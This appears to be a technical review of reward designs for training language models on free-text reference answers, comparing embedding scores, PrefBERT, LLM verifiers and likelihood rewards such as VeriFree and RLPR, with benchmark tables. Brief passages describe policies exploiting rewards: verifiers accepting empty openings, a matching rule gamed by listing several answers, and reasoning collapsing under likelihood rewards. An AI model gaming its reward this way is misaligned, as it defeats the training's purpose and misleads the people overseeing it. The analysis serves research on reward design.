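A corrected cosine can still miss a reversed claim. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, adds two checks:

S = α × S_cos + (1 − α) × [β × S_fact + (1 − β) × S_ent]

S_cos is the cosine similarity. S_fact comes from a model that judges whether each text implies or contradicts the other, and S_ent measures how much the two texts overlap in the entities they mention, such as people and places. The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. In the leaf example, the contradiction check should catch "absorbs" where the reference has "reflects". The reward is +1 if S exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise, so answers lose the partial credit that made similarity attractive. If all the answers in a group fall on the same side of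 the threshold, they get the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from them.

### A small model trained on ratings

Li and colleagues took a different route with PrefBERT, a learned metric with 150 million parameters. It starts from ModernBERT, a network that reads text but doesn't generate it. The input is the reference followed by the policy's answer, with a separator between them. The network condenses the pair into a single vector h and predicts

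r̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where w and b are learned numbers. The target is the pair's quality rating s, from 1 to 5, rescaled to (s − 1)/4, so that a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. Training minimises the squared difference between prediction and target over 19,000 examples. Some come from a collection of long answers with ratings in ten categories, and the rest from one that rates whether answers are correct.

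An embedding model processes the answer and the reference separately, whereas PrefBERT processes them together and can compare their details. The ratings used to train PrefBERT also cover poor answers on the right topic, so training penalizes it for scoring every relevant answer highly. But PrefBERT never receives the question and has to infer it from the reference.

The test of PrefBERT as a reward combined three sets of questions with long answers. ELI5 contains questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, Alpaca contains instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and LongForm pairs texts written by people with instructions that a language model made up to fit them. Together they provided about 29,500 training prompts and 3,300 test prompts, with references that averaged 185 words. The policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which their developer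 had already tuned to follow instructions. Each trained for one pass with GRPO, with a separate run for each reward. One of the rewards came from a reward model with about 20 times as many parameters as PrefBERT.

GPT-4 rated the test answers from 1 to 5 with access to the reference answers. Four of the paper's authors also rated answers from the 3B models to 150 prompts, with the models' names hidden.

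| Reward | 1.5B, GPT-4 rating | 3B, GPT-4 rating | 3B, human rating | 3B, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |

In GPT-4's ratings, PrefBERT improved both models and lifted the smaller one slightly above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which got 3.69. BERTScore and ROUGE-L made both worse. With BERTScore, the share of the 1.5B model's answers that got at least a 4 fell from 38.9% to 6.5%. This is a problem for the simple case for measuring similarity of meaning, because BERTScore does compare meanings, word by word. During training, the average reward rose by only 0.25 with BERTScore and 0.05 with ROUGE-L. Li and colleagues interpret these small gains as a sign that the signal was too weak.

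Chang and colleagues had improved their models with an overlap score, but most of those models started without instruction tuning, and their references were better. Imitating Reddit posts can do more harm to a tuned model, which may explain much of the disagreement. Fine-tuning on the same references also lowered both models' ratings.

PrefBERT's lead is smaller in the human ratings. The policy trained with the reward model, which wrote long answers, fell from first place to last among the trained policies in the table, but the ROUGE-L policy came within 0.05 of PrefBERT's. PrefBERT's figures also contain an error, because its human ratings for the three datasets are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5, which can't average 3.36. If the separate figures are right, its lead over ROUGE-L is about 0.2. Raters may also have recognized the policies even though the names were hidden. All five sample answers from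 the PrefBERT-trained policy open with "Certainly!", and none of the other samples do. Chang and colleagues removed such openings, but Li and colleagues don't mention doing so.

### Agreement or general quality

A score trained on quality ratings may no longer measure agreement with the reference. PrefBERT takes the reference as input, and each answer in its training data was rated against one. But the ten categories used for many of these ratings include emotional intelligence and adaptive communication, which an answer can show without agreeing with the reference.

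The trained policy's formatting suggests that general quality plays a large part. It used Markdown, such as headings and lists, in 81% of its answers, up from 29% before training. The model fine-tuned on the references used it in only 16%, so the references probably contain little of it. Raters' preference for a tidy layout therefore explains the increase more easily than agreement with the references does.

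One of the paper's examples is harder to defend. Asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, the PrefBERT-trained policy described a technology entrepreneur who founded a furniture website. The reference, from a larger Qwen model, and the untrained model's answer both describe an Indian film actor. Li and colleagues still present the entrepreneur answer as the better one, praising its depth and narrative structure. They don't give its PrefBERT score, and one example is little evidence of how often this happens.

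A direct test would be to score each answer against its own reference and then against the reference for a different question. If the score barely fell, PrefBERT would be making little use of the reference and would in effect be a small reward model. Li and colleagues don't report such a test. Relying less on the reference might even help when the references are casual Reddit posts, some of them wrong. But PrefBERT's results would then be weaker evidence that rewarding similarity of meaning works.

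### Mixing several scores

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, combine several scores to train Qwen3-8B on Chinese medical questions. They work at the Chinese company Baidu, and their reward is a weighted sum:

r = α₁ r_format + α₂ r_ROUGE + α₃ r_rerank + α₄ r_judge

The format score is 1 if the answer has the required tags and 0 otherwise. The ROUGE-L score counts characters, which avoids having to split Chinese into words. The reranker, a type of network that search engines use to order results, treats the reference as a query and rates the answer's relevance to it. A language model reads the question, the reference and the policy's reasoning, and grades the reasoning for logic (35%), medical accuracy (30%), consideration of other diagnoses (20%), and depth and organisation (15%). Zeng and colleagues don't report the α weights.

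A mixture is appealing because a policy has to satisfy several measures at once. But the judge doesn't grade the final advice, which affects the reward only through its tags, its relevance to the reference and the characters they share. Advice to take the opposite treatment could still be highly relevant. The reranker also has little room to separate answers on one of the two datasets, a set of urology cases, where every policy in the main comparison scored between 0.94 and 0.98.

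The scores can also move in opposite directions. One experiment trained only on answers that scored above their group's average. On general medical questions, this raised the judge's score from 0.649 under ordinary GRPO to 0.783, but lowered ROUGE-L from 0.186 to 0.147 and the reranker's score from 0.783 to 0.688. The average of the three scores was 0.539 for both policies. Zeng and colleagues did not have people judge the answers, so it is unknown which policy gives better medical advice.

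## The case for asking a model whether two answers agree

An embedding score needs an added contradiction check before it can catch an answer that reverses the reference. A simpler method is to give a language model the question, the reference and the policy's answer, and ask whether the two answers agree. In the leaf example, a capable model should accept the answer about pigment sending green light back and reject the one in which chlorophyll absorbs green, because it can compare the claims and not just the words. It can also use the question, which matters when the question specifies the unit or precision of the answer. Supporters argue that this makes reinforcement learning possible in any subject with reference answers, since nobody has to write matching rules for chemistry or law.

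### What the verifier receives and returns

Su and colleagues give the verifier the question, the reference and the final step of the policy's answer. The verifier must reply with one word, YES if the final step matches the reference exactly, or NO if it doesn't match or if the answer is unclear or incomplete. The final step is the last non-empty line, so the policy can reason in any way before it, and the verifier never checks that reasoning.

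The reward can be binary (1 or 0) or graded. In the graded version, a YES earns the probability that the verifier gave to YES, and a NO earns one minus the probability that it gave to NO, so a NO at 0.8 earns 0.2. The graded reward measures how sure the verifier is that the answers match, not how much of the reference the answer covers, so an answer that gets half of the reference right could easily earn close to zero.

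In *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the verifier reasons before it decides. A program first extracts a short final answer from the policy's response. The verifier, called General-Verifier, then compares that answer with the reference and ends with "true" or "false". A response with no extractable answer earns −0.5. A response whose answer is judged to match earns 1, minus 0.05 for each unit of difference in length from the reference, with the deduction capped at 0.5. Ma and colleagues present the deduction as a way to discourage long answers, but it also applies to correct answers that are shorter than the reference.

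It isn't clear how much the reasoning helps. Su and colleagues leave open whether a verifier needs it to compare two conclusions.

### Training a small verifier on a larger one's verdicts

The verifier has to process every answer the policy samples, so a large one takes a lot of compute. *VerifyBench*, a test of verifiers, estimates that verifying the answers takes about as much compute as generating them. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) objects to the approach partly because the verifier must be a strong model, it takes up memory during training, and the policy may learn to exploit it.

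Using a small model as the verifier without further training makes the policy less accurate. When Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models as verifiers, the policy reached 62.7% on school mathematics with the 72-billion-parameter model and 58.8% with the 7-billion-parameter one. They therefore trained the small model to reproduce the large one's verdicts.

Su and colleagues trained a policy on 40,000 questions, half from school mathematics and half from college exams, with the 72-billion-parameter model as verifier. The policy produced four answers per question, and they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on all 160,000 answers and their verdicts. Because the answers came from a policy in the middle of training, they varied in quality and formatting, which Su and colleagues expected to make the verifier more robust. With the trained 7-billion verifier, the policy reached 62.5% on mathematics,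 nearly the same as with the larger one.

General-Verifier is smaller still, at 1.5 billion parameters, and its training labels come from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ma and colleagues started with about 5 million instructions collected from websites. They went back to the original pages, dropped questions without a human-written answer, and had another Gemini model keep those with a short answer that could clearly be right or wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash then attempted each remaining question eight times. Ma and colleagues removed questions it got right every time, as too easy, and those it got wrong every time, as probably faulty. That left about 230,000 questions for training the policy. They used the Gemini attempts and the verdicts on them to train the verifier.

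Neither method needs people to label answers, which is a large part of their appeal. But each small verifier learns both correct and incorrect verdicts from its teacher.

### Gains over matching by rule

Su and colleagues compared their verifiers with a rule that accepts any answer containing the reference text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions for each of the two kinds of test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same question.

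| Reward | School mathematics | College exams, many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| 72-billion verifier, binary | 61.6 | 28.4 |
| Trained 7-billion verifier, binary | 63.0 | 28.1 |
| Trained 7-billion verifier, graded | 62.9 | 30.0 |

The rule already accounts for most of the improvement. On the exams, graded output beat binary output with two of the three training methods and made no difference with the third. The gains by subject varied with the training method, so these results don't show which subjects benefit most. With RLOO, the binary verifier's advantage over the rule was 5.9 points in the humanities and 1.1 in science and engineering, but with the related method REINFORCE it was 0.7 and 3.7.

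More training data widened the gap. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the policy trained with the verifier improved from 30.8% to 35.0% on the exams, while the policy trained with the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, barely above the untrained model. The fall might be because the rule accepts any answer that contains the reference text, so a policy could get more reward by naming several candidate answers, but Su and colleagues don't examine this. On two other question collections, the verifier beat the rule by about 10 points.

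For all of these figures, the test answers were graded by the same 72-billion-parameter model used to train the small verifier, so a policy that learned to produce answers this model wrongly accepts would also score well on the test. Su and colleagues found close agreement between this grader and OpenAI's GPT-4o, but no human marked the answers.

Ma and colleagues avoid most of this problem by testing on public benchmarks, several of which are multiple-choice. They trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps with either General-Verifier or Math-Verify, a library of rules for comparing mathematical answers. General-Verifier came out ahead on all four measures, but not by much:

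| Benchmark | General-Verifier | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 60.1 | 58.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, many subjects) | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Mathematics, average | 50.4 | 50.0 |

These gains are surprisingly small given how differently the two verifiers treat correct answers. In a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, General-Verifier accepted 78.7% and Math-Verify 22.2%. For example, Math-Verify rejected "4.9 N·m" when the reference was "4.9 J", although the units are equivalent. One likely reason is that rejecting a correct answer often just wastes a question. If Math-Verify rejects every answer in a group, the policy learns nothing from that group, but it isn't misled either. The policy trained with Math-Verify stopped improving on MMLU-Pro after about 60 steps, while the policy trained with General-Verifier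 kept improving, so a longer run might have produced a larger gap.

General-Verifier helped most in physics and engineering, and where answers take many forms, such as lists and phrases. It helped less in economics, where more of the questions are multiple-choice. The 78.7% does not measure false positives, because the sample contained only answers that Gemini had accepted.

The full recipe raised Qwen2.5-7B from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, with gains of about 17 points in chemistry and mathematics, 8 in history and 7 in law. But training on the mathematics questions alone raised it to 56.9%. Rewarding answers in other subjects as well added a modest two points on MMLU-Pro and 4.4 on SuperGPQA.

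### How often verifiers are wrong

Cohen's kappa, which Chang and colleagues used for their two annotators, is also the usual measure of agreement between a verifier and human graders:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of answers on which the two agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both accept half of the answers, p_e is 0.5, and 95% agreement gives a kappa of 0.90. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a kappa of exactly that size between human judgements and a 7-billion verifier on 500 answers to mathematics and general questions. They had trained it on Su and colleagues' 160,000 examples plus 20,000 contentless openings labelled NO, after finding that many verifiers accept answers with nothing in them.

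Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, built a larger test from 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from a language model. At least two people judged every answer. For a harder version, they collected answers on which five strong models had split three to two, and kept 1,000 of them after human checks. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, ran the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4 mini on both tests. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts reported in the two papers.

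| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| Su and colleagues' 7-billion verifier | 94.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.3 | 90.3 |

In the hard version, 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a verifier that always returned NO would score 70.9%. GPT-4o and Su and colleagues' verifier did hardly better. Math-Verify's 76.0% is probably due in large part to its tendency to reject answers.

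Without the reference answer, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 95.8% to 78.9% on VerifyBench. Yan and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with verifiers of different quality. Verifiers that did well on VerifyBench produced larger gains, while weak ones sometimes left the policy worse than before training.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the tests themselves. GPT-5.4 mini disagreed with the human labels on between 4% and 13% of answers across four tests, with the worst result on scientific questions. Zhao, Shi and Shi collected its recurring mistakes on separate examples and turned many of them into small programs that settle the clear cases before the model is used. This raised average agreement with the labels from 91.0% to 93.1%. They then read 80 of the remaining disagreements and attributed 53 to faulty labels or ambiguous questions,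 and 27 to the verifier. Whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π, for instance, depends on whether the question requires an exact value.

Accuracy on a balanced test also overstates the share of training rewards that go to correct answers. Suppose a verifier misjudges 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the policy gets 15% of its answers right, as Qwen2.5-7B did on the exam questions before training. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts about 143 correct ones and 43 wrong ones, so 23% of the rewarded answers are wrong. Training can still work, because a correct answer is 19 times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, and the share of rewards going to wrong answers falls as the policy improves. As with any reward, systematic errors do more harm than random ones.

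### When the reference is a page long

Nearly all of this evidence concerns short answers. Su and colleagues' verifier receives one line, Ma and colleagues kept only questions with short answers, and Yan and colleagues excluded proofs and open-ended questions from their test. Researchers use short answers partly for convenience, but these also suit a yes-or-no verdict because they usually make one claim, which either matches or doesn't. Even with short answers, verifiers do worse when meaning matters more than form. On VerifyBench, GPT-4o correctly judged about 93% of short texts that call for a specific string and 85% of those where only the meaning has to match.

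Suppose the reference is a page of advice on a sprained ankle. One answer covers everything except when to see a doctor. Another covers everything but also recommends antibiotics. Neither matches exactly, so a strict verifier rejects both, while a lenient one might accept both. Either way, the rewards don't show which answer is better. Graded output doesn't solve this, because it only reflects the verifier's confidence in its verdict.

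The reference doesn't mention the antibiotics, so the verifier can't judge them just by comparing the two texts and has to rely on its own medical knowledge. It also has to recognize when order matters, as it does for the steps of a treatment but not for a list of symptoms. Emphasis is even harder to judge, since an answer can contain every point in the reference but leave the urgent one until the last paragraph.

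*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) offers some evidence on how recent models handle partial agreement, although it compares long outputs with lists of requirements rather than with reference answers. Models often counted partial evidence as fully satisfying a requirement, and they also invented requirements, such as specific wording. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on programming tasks. A vote among three such models might therefore remove many errors, at three times the cost.

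The most direct test with long references comes from German law. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used exam cases in which a student must name the relevant legal rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and reach a conclusion. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, received the case, a full reference solution and the answer. It scored ten aspects, such as the correctness of the result and the application of the law to the facts, and these scores added up to a mark out of 100 rather than a yes or no.

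The judge was tested on 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person with AI tools, and one by a language model. Three people marked each solution without knowing where it came from. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human mark, and its pass-or-fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60, well below the 0.90 for short answers. But the human markers also disagreed with each other, with an average gap of 24 points between the highest and lowest marks for the same solution. The judge's marks differed from the human average by about 11 points.

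Nagl and colleagues then tested whether the judge could replace a human marker. For each of the five markers, they compared how closely the judge and that marker agreed with the other four, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. To pass, the judge had to match or beat at least half of the markers after this allowance. It passed on human-written solutions, where it did so against three of the five, but failed on model-written ones, where it did so against none. Five other judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also did worse on model-written solutions.

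This is a serious problem for using such a judge as a reward, because in training every answer is model-written. One possible cause is that language models write fluently, and fluent legal prose can hide a missing step in the argument. But the sample is very small. With 15 model-written solutions and three marks each, a marker contributed about nine marks on average, against the 50 to 100 that the test's designers recommend. The test also requires positive evidence that the judge does as well as the human markers, so even a good judge could easily fail on so few cases. The pass on human-written solutions is just as uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 95% of markers. The judge's correlation with human marks fell from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.64 on model-written ones, which also suggests that it marks model-written solutions less well, but this comes from the same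 small sample.

The judge and the markers disagreed mostly about presentation and about solutions that reached their result by a different route from the reference. In training, the second kind of disagreement could penalize correct answers that differ from the reference.

The study also found that METEOR, a word-overlap score, correlated with the human marks on the same 45 solutions almost as well as the model judge did, at about 0.72 compared with 0.76. German exam solutions follow a fixed pattern and cite the same statutes, which favours an overlap score. A policy trained on METEOR could learn to reproduce the pattern without learning to make the argument, but Nagl and colleagues didn't train a policy on either score.

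## The case for rewarding the probability of the reference

Supporters of likelihood rewards want to avoid using a judge or a metric, partly because model verifiers take compute and may judge long answers unreliably. A language model can compute the probability of any text, so the policy can reason about a question and then be rewarded with the probability it gives the reference. The reward is higher when the reasoning leads towards the expert's answer.

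*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) used an early form of this reward, the logarithm of the probability. Two methods from 2025 made the idea better known. Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, and Yu, Ji and colleagues introduced the other method in *RLPR*.

### From a checker to a probability

Let z be the reasoning that the policy samples for a question x, y the answer it then writes, and a the reference. Suppose a checker gives 1 if y is identical to a, and 0 otherwise. The average reward over all the answers that could follow z is

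Σ_y π(y | x, z) × [y = a] = π(a | x, z)

where the bracket is 1 when the two texts are identical and 0 when they differ. Only one term of the sum survives. The probability of the reference is therefore the success rate that the checker would measure over many samples, and nobody has to sample or check an answer to find it. Training maximises its average over the reasoning:

J = E[ π(a | x, z) ] = Σ_z π(z | x) × π(a | x, z)

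Both factors depend on the policy's parameters. Applying the product rule, and replacing each ∇π by π times ∇ log π, gives

∇J = E[ π(a | x, z) × ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a | x, z) ) ]

The first term in the inner brackets is reinforcement learning on the reasoning, with the probability of the reference as the reward. The second is fine-tuning on the reference, weighted by the same probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no term for the reference, because its reward doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. Here the policy computes the reward, so training can also raise the reward directly.

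Zhou and colleagues think the weight on the second term matters. Suppose the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the reference is 6. A method that always gives the reference a weight of 1 teaches the policy to write 6 after an argument for 7. If the weight is instead the probability of the reference, which is low here, this example has almost no effect.

### A small example

Suppose the question is which pigment makes leaves look green, and the reference is "chlorophyll". The policy samples two pieces of reasoning, z₁ and z₂. z₁ describes a pigment that absorbs red and blue light, and the policy then gives "chlorophyll" a probability of 0.6. z₂ mistakenly describes the pigment in carrots, and the policy then gives "chlorophyll" a probability of 0.1.

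VeriFree subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other samples for the same question. The advantage is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for z₁ and −0.5 for z₂. It applies this only to the reasoning term and leaves the weights on the reference as they are, so the estimated gradient is

½ × [ 0.5 ∇ log π(z₁ | x) − 0.5 ∇ log π(z₂ | x) + 0.6 ∇ log π(a | x, z₁) + 0.1 ∇ log π(a | x, z₂) ]

If the policy produces only these two pieces of reasoning, each half of the time, J is 0.35. Raising the share of z₁ to 60% lifts J to 0.40. Also raising the probability of "chlorophyll" after z₁ to 0.65 lifts J to 0.43.

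An exact-match checker would have to sample an answer after each piece of reasoning. With these probabilities, it would reward only z₁ in 54% of cases and only z₂ in 4%. In the other 42%, both would get the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing about which reasoning was better. The likelihood reward always ranks z₁ first. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that the variance of the checker's gradient estimate equals the variance of VeriFree's plus a nonnegative term from sampling the answer.

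The proof assumes that exactly one string is correct. If "chlorophyll a" is also acceptable, the success rate is the sum of the two strings' probabilities, but the reward counts only one of them.

### VeriFree on short answers

The policy writes a full response, and the training program replaces the answer in it with the reference. Computing the probability of the reference takes a single pass through the policy, which is much less work than generating text. The same character can belong to different tokens depending on what follows it, so cutting the response at the visible boundary between reasoning and answer made training unstable. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut one character earlier.

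They took the questions that Ma and colleagues had collected for General-Reasoner and kept only those with references shorter than seven tokens. Another model then filtered out poor data, leaving about 61,000 questions. They trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes, with eight responses per question. For comparison, they trained the same models with General-Verifier's verdicts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two large multiple-choice tests.

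| Policy | Test | Before training | General-Verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

Either reward produces most of the gain over the untrained model, and VeriFree never leads the verifier by more than 1.3 points. Results on smaller mathematics tests were mixed. The 8-billion-parameter policy got 25.2% on the AIME competition with VeriFree and 17.8% with the verifier, but on the Minerva set it got 30.5% with VeriFree and 39.0% with the verifier. The safest reading is that dropping the verifier does little or no harm when answers are short. Because the main tests are multiple-choice, a policy can't have gained on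 them by learning the references' wording.

A weaker piece of evidence is that accuracy on MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.82 with the average probability of the reference during training. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the probability measures reasoning ability, but both quantities rise as training goes on, and any two rising curves correlate.

A more useful experiment tested the assumption that only one string is correct. Zhou and colleagues collected several equivalent correct answers to each question in a mathematics dataset and trained the smallest model with and without them. The extra answers helped only slightly. They think a pretrained model already has a general grasp of which answers are correct, so training on one form carries over to others. This is plausible for "8/5" and "1.6", but an essay has far more correct forms, and they differ in more than notation.

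The VeriFree paper also compares its method with JEPO and LaTRO (from *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*), which use the logarithm of the probability and always give the reference a weight of 1. On the 61,000 questions, policies trained with JEPO or LaTRO wrote less and less reasoning until almost none was left, and the JEPO policy ended up worse than the untrained model. The differences were much smaller on cleaner mathematics data. On one test, for example, JEPO scored 83.0% and VeriFree scored 84.6%.

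### Averaging over the tokens

The probability of a whole answer is a product, so one unlikely token can ruin it. Yu and colleagues give the example of a three-token reference whose tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference that may only reflect a synonym in the first position. Their method, RLPR, uses the mean instead:

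r = (1/|a|) × Σₜ π(aₜ | x, z, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where |a| is the number of tokens in the reference. The two scores become 0.537 and 0.550.

RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning and sets negative results to zero. This should keep rewards from being higher just because the reference is easy to guess from the question. Under GRPO, the subtraction would cancel out of the advantage because it is the same for every response to a question. Only the floor at zero would matter, because it gives the same reward to all reasoning that lowered the reference's score.

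RLPR further reduces noise by discarding questions whose rewards hardly vary, using a threshold that follows the recent average spread of rewards. This addresses the problem of nearly identical scores, which also affects BLEU rewards.

Unlike VeriFree, RLPR has no term that fine-tunes on the reference. It treats the score as an ordinary reward for the whole response, including the policy's own answer, even though the scoring step discards that answer. Two responses with the same reasoning but different final answers therefore get the same reward, so the method relies on good reasoning usually leading to a good answer.

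Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 of Ma and colleagues' questions, without the mathematical ones. They tested the policy on four general sets of questions and three mathematical ones:

| Reward | General questions | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Rule | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| General-Verifier | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RLPR | 56.1 | 53.6 |

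RLPR scored highest, but a matching rule was only a point behind on the overall average. The gap was larger with Llama-3.1-8B, at 42.3 against 38.5. Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree's published code with two prompts and reported the better result.

Using the mean made the biggest difference in RLPR. Replacing it with the whole-answer probability reduced accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. Leaving out either the subtraction or the filter lowered accuracy by about three points. VeriFree uses the whole-answer probability successfully, but only with references shorter than seven tokens.

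Yu and colleagues also checked the reward against human judgement. Annotators marked eight responses to each question, and the test used 50 questions per dataset that had both right and wrong responses. It measured the chance that a correct response gets a higher reward than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On general questions the rule scored 0.61 and General-Verifier 0.69. RLPR's reward was at least 20% better than General-Verifier, even when it came from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The sample is small, but the results support the central claim that the probability contains usable information about correctness.

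### What changes when the reference is long

The first difficulty is that the probability of a whole reference is tiny. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, measured how well Llama-3.2-3B predicts written mathematical proofs. Before training, the model gave each token a typical probability of about 0.28. At that rate a reference of 200 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², and the policy can't learn from a reward that small. Dividing by the group's standard deviation wouldn't help much. If one piece of reasoning makes every token 1% more probable, the whole reference becomes about seven times more probable, so a single response would get nearly all the credit for a trivial difference.

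Averaging over tokens solves this, but most tokens in a long text reflect its wording rather than its facts. Suppose five tokens in a 100-token reference carry the facts that the model has to find by reasoning. Raising their probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.04 to the mean. Raising the other 95 by 0.05 each, perhaps because the reasoning happens to be written in the same style, adds slightly more. The formula also predicts each token from the reference's earlier tokens, so after a few sentences the reference supplies most of the context and the reasoning matters less.

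The likelihood reward also uses a long reference as a proxy for every other good answer. In the leaf example, reasoning that leads to the correct answer about pigment may make the reference less probable because the reference is worded differently. The reward would then fall even though the answer is right.

Zhou and colleagues also tested longer references, using Ma and colleagues' data without the seven-token limit. The results hardly changed, with 63.2% on MMLU-Pro compared with 63.5% with the limit. But Ma and colleagues had already selected questions with short answers, so the test provides little evidence about paragraph-length references.

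### Attempts on long answers

The obvious way to handle tiny probabilities is to take their logarithm, which turns 10⁻¹¹² into about −258. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability as a finer-grained signal than a yes-or-no verdict. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested it on long texts by training two 3-billion-parameter models on about 50,000 proofs and, separately, on about 50,000 general instructions with mostly long answers. They measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical probability of a token in the reference, so lower is better. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, with the length of the reasoning in tokens, including formatting.

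| Reward | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: reasoning | Instructions: perplexity | Instructions: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.27 | 226 | 4.04 | 84 |
| Whole-answer probability, as in VeriFree | 3.27 | 225 | 3.66 | 17 |
| Mean token probability, as in RLPR | 2.78 | 10 | 2.46 | 15 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5 | 2.44 | 17 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 2.77 | 5 | 2.44 | 5 |

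As expected, rewarding the whole-answer probability taught the policy nothing about proofs. Rewarding the mean or the logarithm did as well as fine-tuning, but the policy achieved this by no longer reasoning, so the training was in effect fine-tuning on the references.

This collapse is a serious problem for a method meant to reward good reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer reasoning went with a lower log-probability of the reference, perhaps because the models had not learnt to write such answers after reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore favours short reasoning from the start. Penalising short reasoning, or keeping the policy closer to its starting point, preserved the length but made the predictions worse. Fine-tuning the model first on references that followed its own reasoning also kept the reasoning long, but the model then only matched plain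 fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that JEPO's developers eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers with about ten times as much training, so the collapse may not be inevitable.

Rewarding the log-probability also has a drawback on short answers. This reward is much lower for a probability of 0.0001 than for 0.01, though the policy will almost certainly be wrong in either case, so the policy learns to spread probability over more answers. On a mathematics test, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 56% accuracy with either reward when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled its answers, it reached 44% after training on log-probability and 53% after training on whole-answer probability.

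Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the reference, and a model can improve at that without writing better answers. Jiang, Wang and colleagues tested the answers themselves in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They point out that the experiments with VeriFree and RLPR used references of about ten words. They trained several models with RLPR's reward on 10,000 open-ended instructions, with references from GPT-4o-mini, and averaged the scores on five benchmarks, most of which are graded by a language model.

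With Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 36.7, slightly above the 36.3 from fine-tuning on the same 10,000 references. The untrained model averaged 11.6, training with BLEU as the reward reached 31.6, and training with a reward model reached 37.3. Jiang and colleagues' method, which turns the reference into checks, averaged 39.8. RLPR also scored slightly higher than fine-tuning with Qwen2.5-3B (27.5 against 26.7) and Llama-3.1-8B (43.3 against 43.1).

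So the likelihood reward is useful on long answers, and it clearly beat BLEU. But it scored so close to fine-tuning that the results fit Kwiatkowski and colleagues' finding. It also saved only a modest amount of compute compared with the reward model. RLPR's reward added 6.4% to the time of a training step, because the policy has to process the reference once for every response, while the reward model added 8.3% and BLEU added 0.7%. These figures come from developers of a rival method, although they are averages over three runs.

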